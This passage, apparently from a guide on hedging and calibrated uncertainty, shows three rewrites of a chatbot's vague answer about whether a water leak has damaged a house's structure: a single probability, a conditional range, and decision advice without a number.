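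Some statements need no hedge. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. "Wood that stays wet can rot" is clearer without "it is possible that", and leaving out needless hedges makes the remaining ones more noticeable.

### The leak answer, rewritten

The original answer was "There is a real plausibility that the leak has affected the structure." The three versions below are illustrations with invented probabilities. The version a chatbot should give depends on the information it has.

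An uncertain answer can be made clear by giving one number, as in this example: "There is about a 30% chance that a surveyor who opens the wall this month will tell you to replace a joist. I'm going by the six months of dripping and the soft patch you describe."

The answer gives an event, a date and a probability of 30%. If 60 out of 100 homeowners who received this answer had to replace a joist by that date, the model was badly calibrated. The homeowner can also compare 30% with their own threshold for paying for an inspection. They would pay $500 for one that saves $5,000 if the joist needs replacing, but not $800 for one that saves $2,000. They can also correct the reason given for the estimate if it's mistaken.

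An uncertain answer can be clear if it gives a range and explains what the range depends on: "There's a 20 to 60% chance that a surveyor who opens the wall this month will tell you to replace a joist. It's near 20% if the drip started in the past few weeks, and near 60% if it has been going since last winter."

This version suits a homeowner who hasn't mentioned how long the pipe has leaked. It commits the model to two probabilities, which a researcher could test on separate groups of houses, and to the claim that the age of the leak makes a large difference. The homeowner can pay for the $500 inspection without finding out more, because the whole range is above 10%. Before deciding on the $800 inspection, they need to work out when the leak began.

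**An answer can support a decision without giving a number.** "I can't estimate the chance of rot, because I don't know how long the pipe has leaked or whether the floor feels soft. If the floor gives under your weight, I'd keep off it and book an inspection this week. If it feels firm and the leak is only a few days old, I'd repair the pipe and check the floor again in a month."

This answer contains no forecast, so nobody can score its calibration. But it gives two pieces of advice and identifies the two facts to find out, and a surveyor could disagree with the advice or with the choice of facts. The same answer would be an evasion if the homeowner had already described a soft floor and six months of dripping, because the question would already contain those facts.
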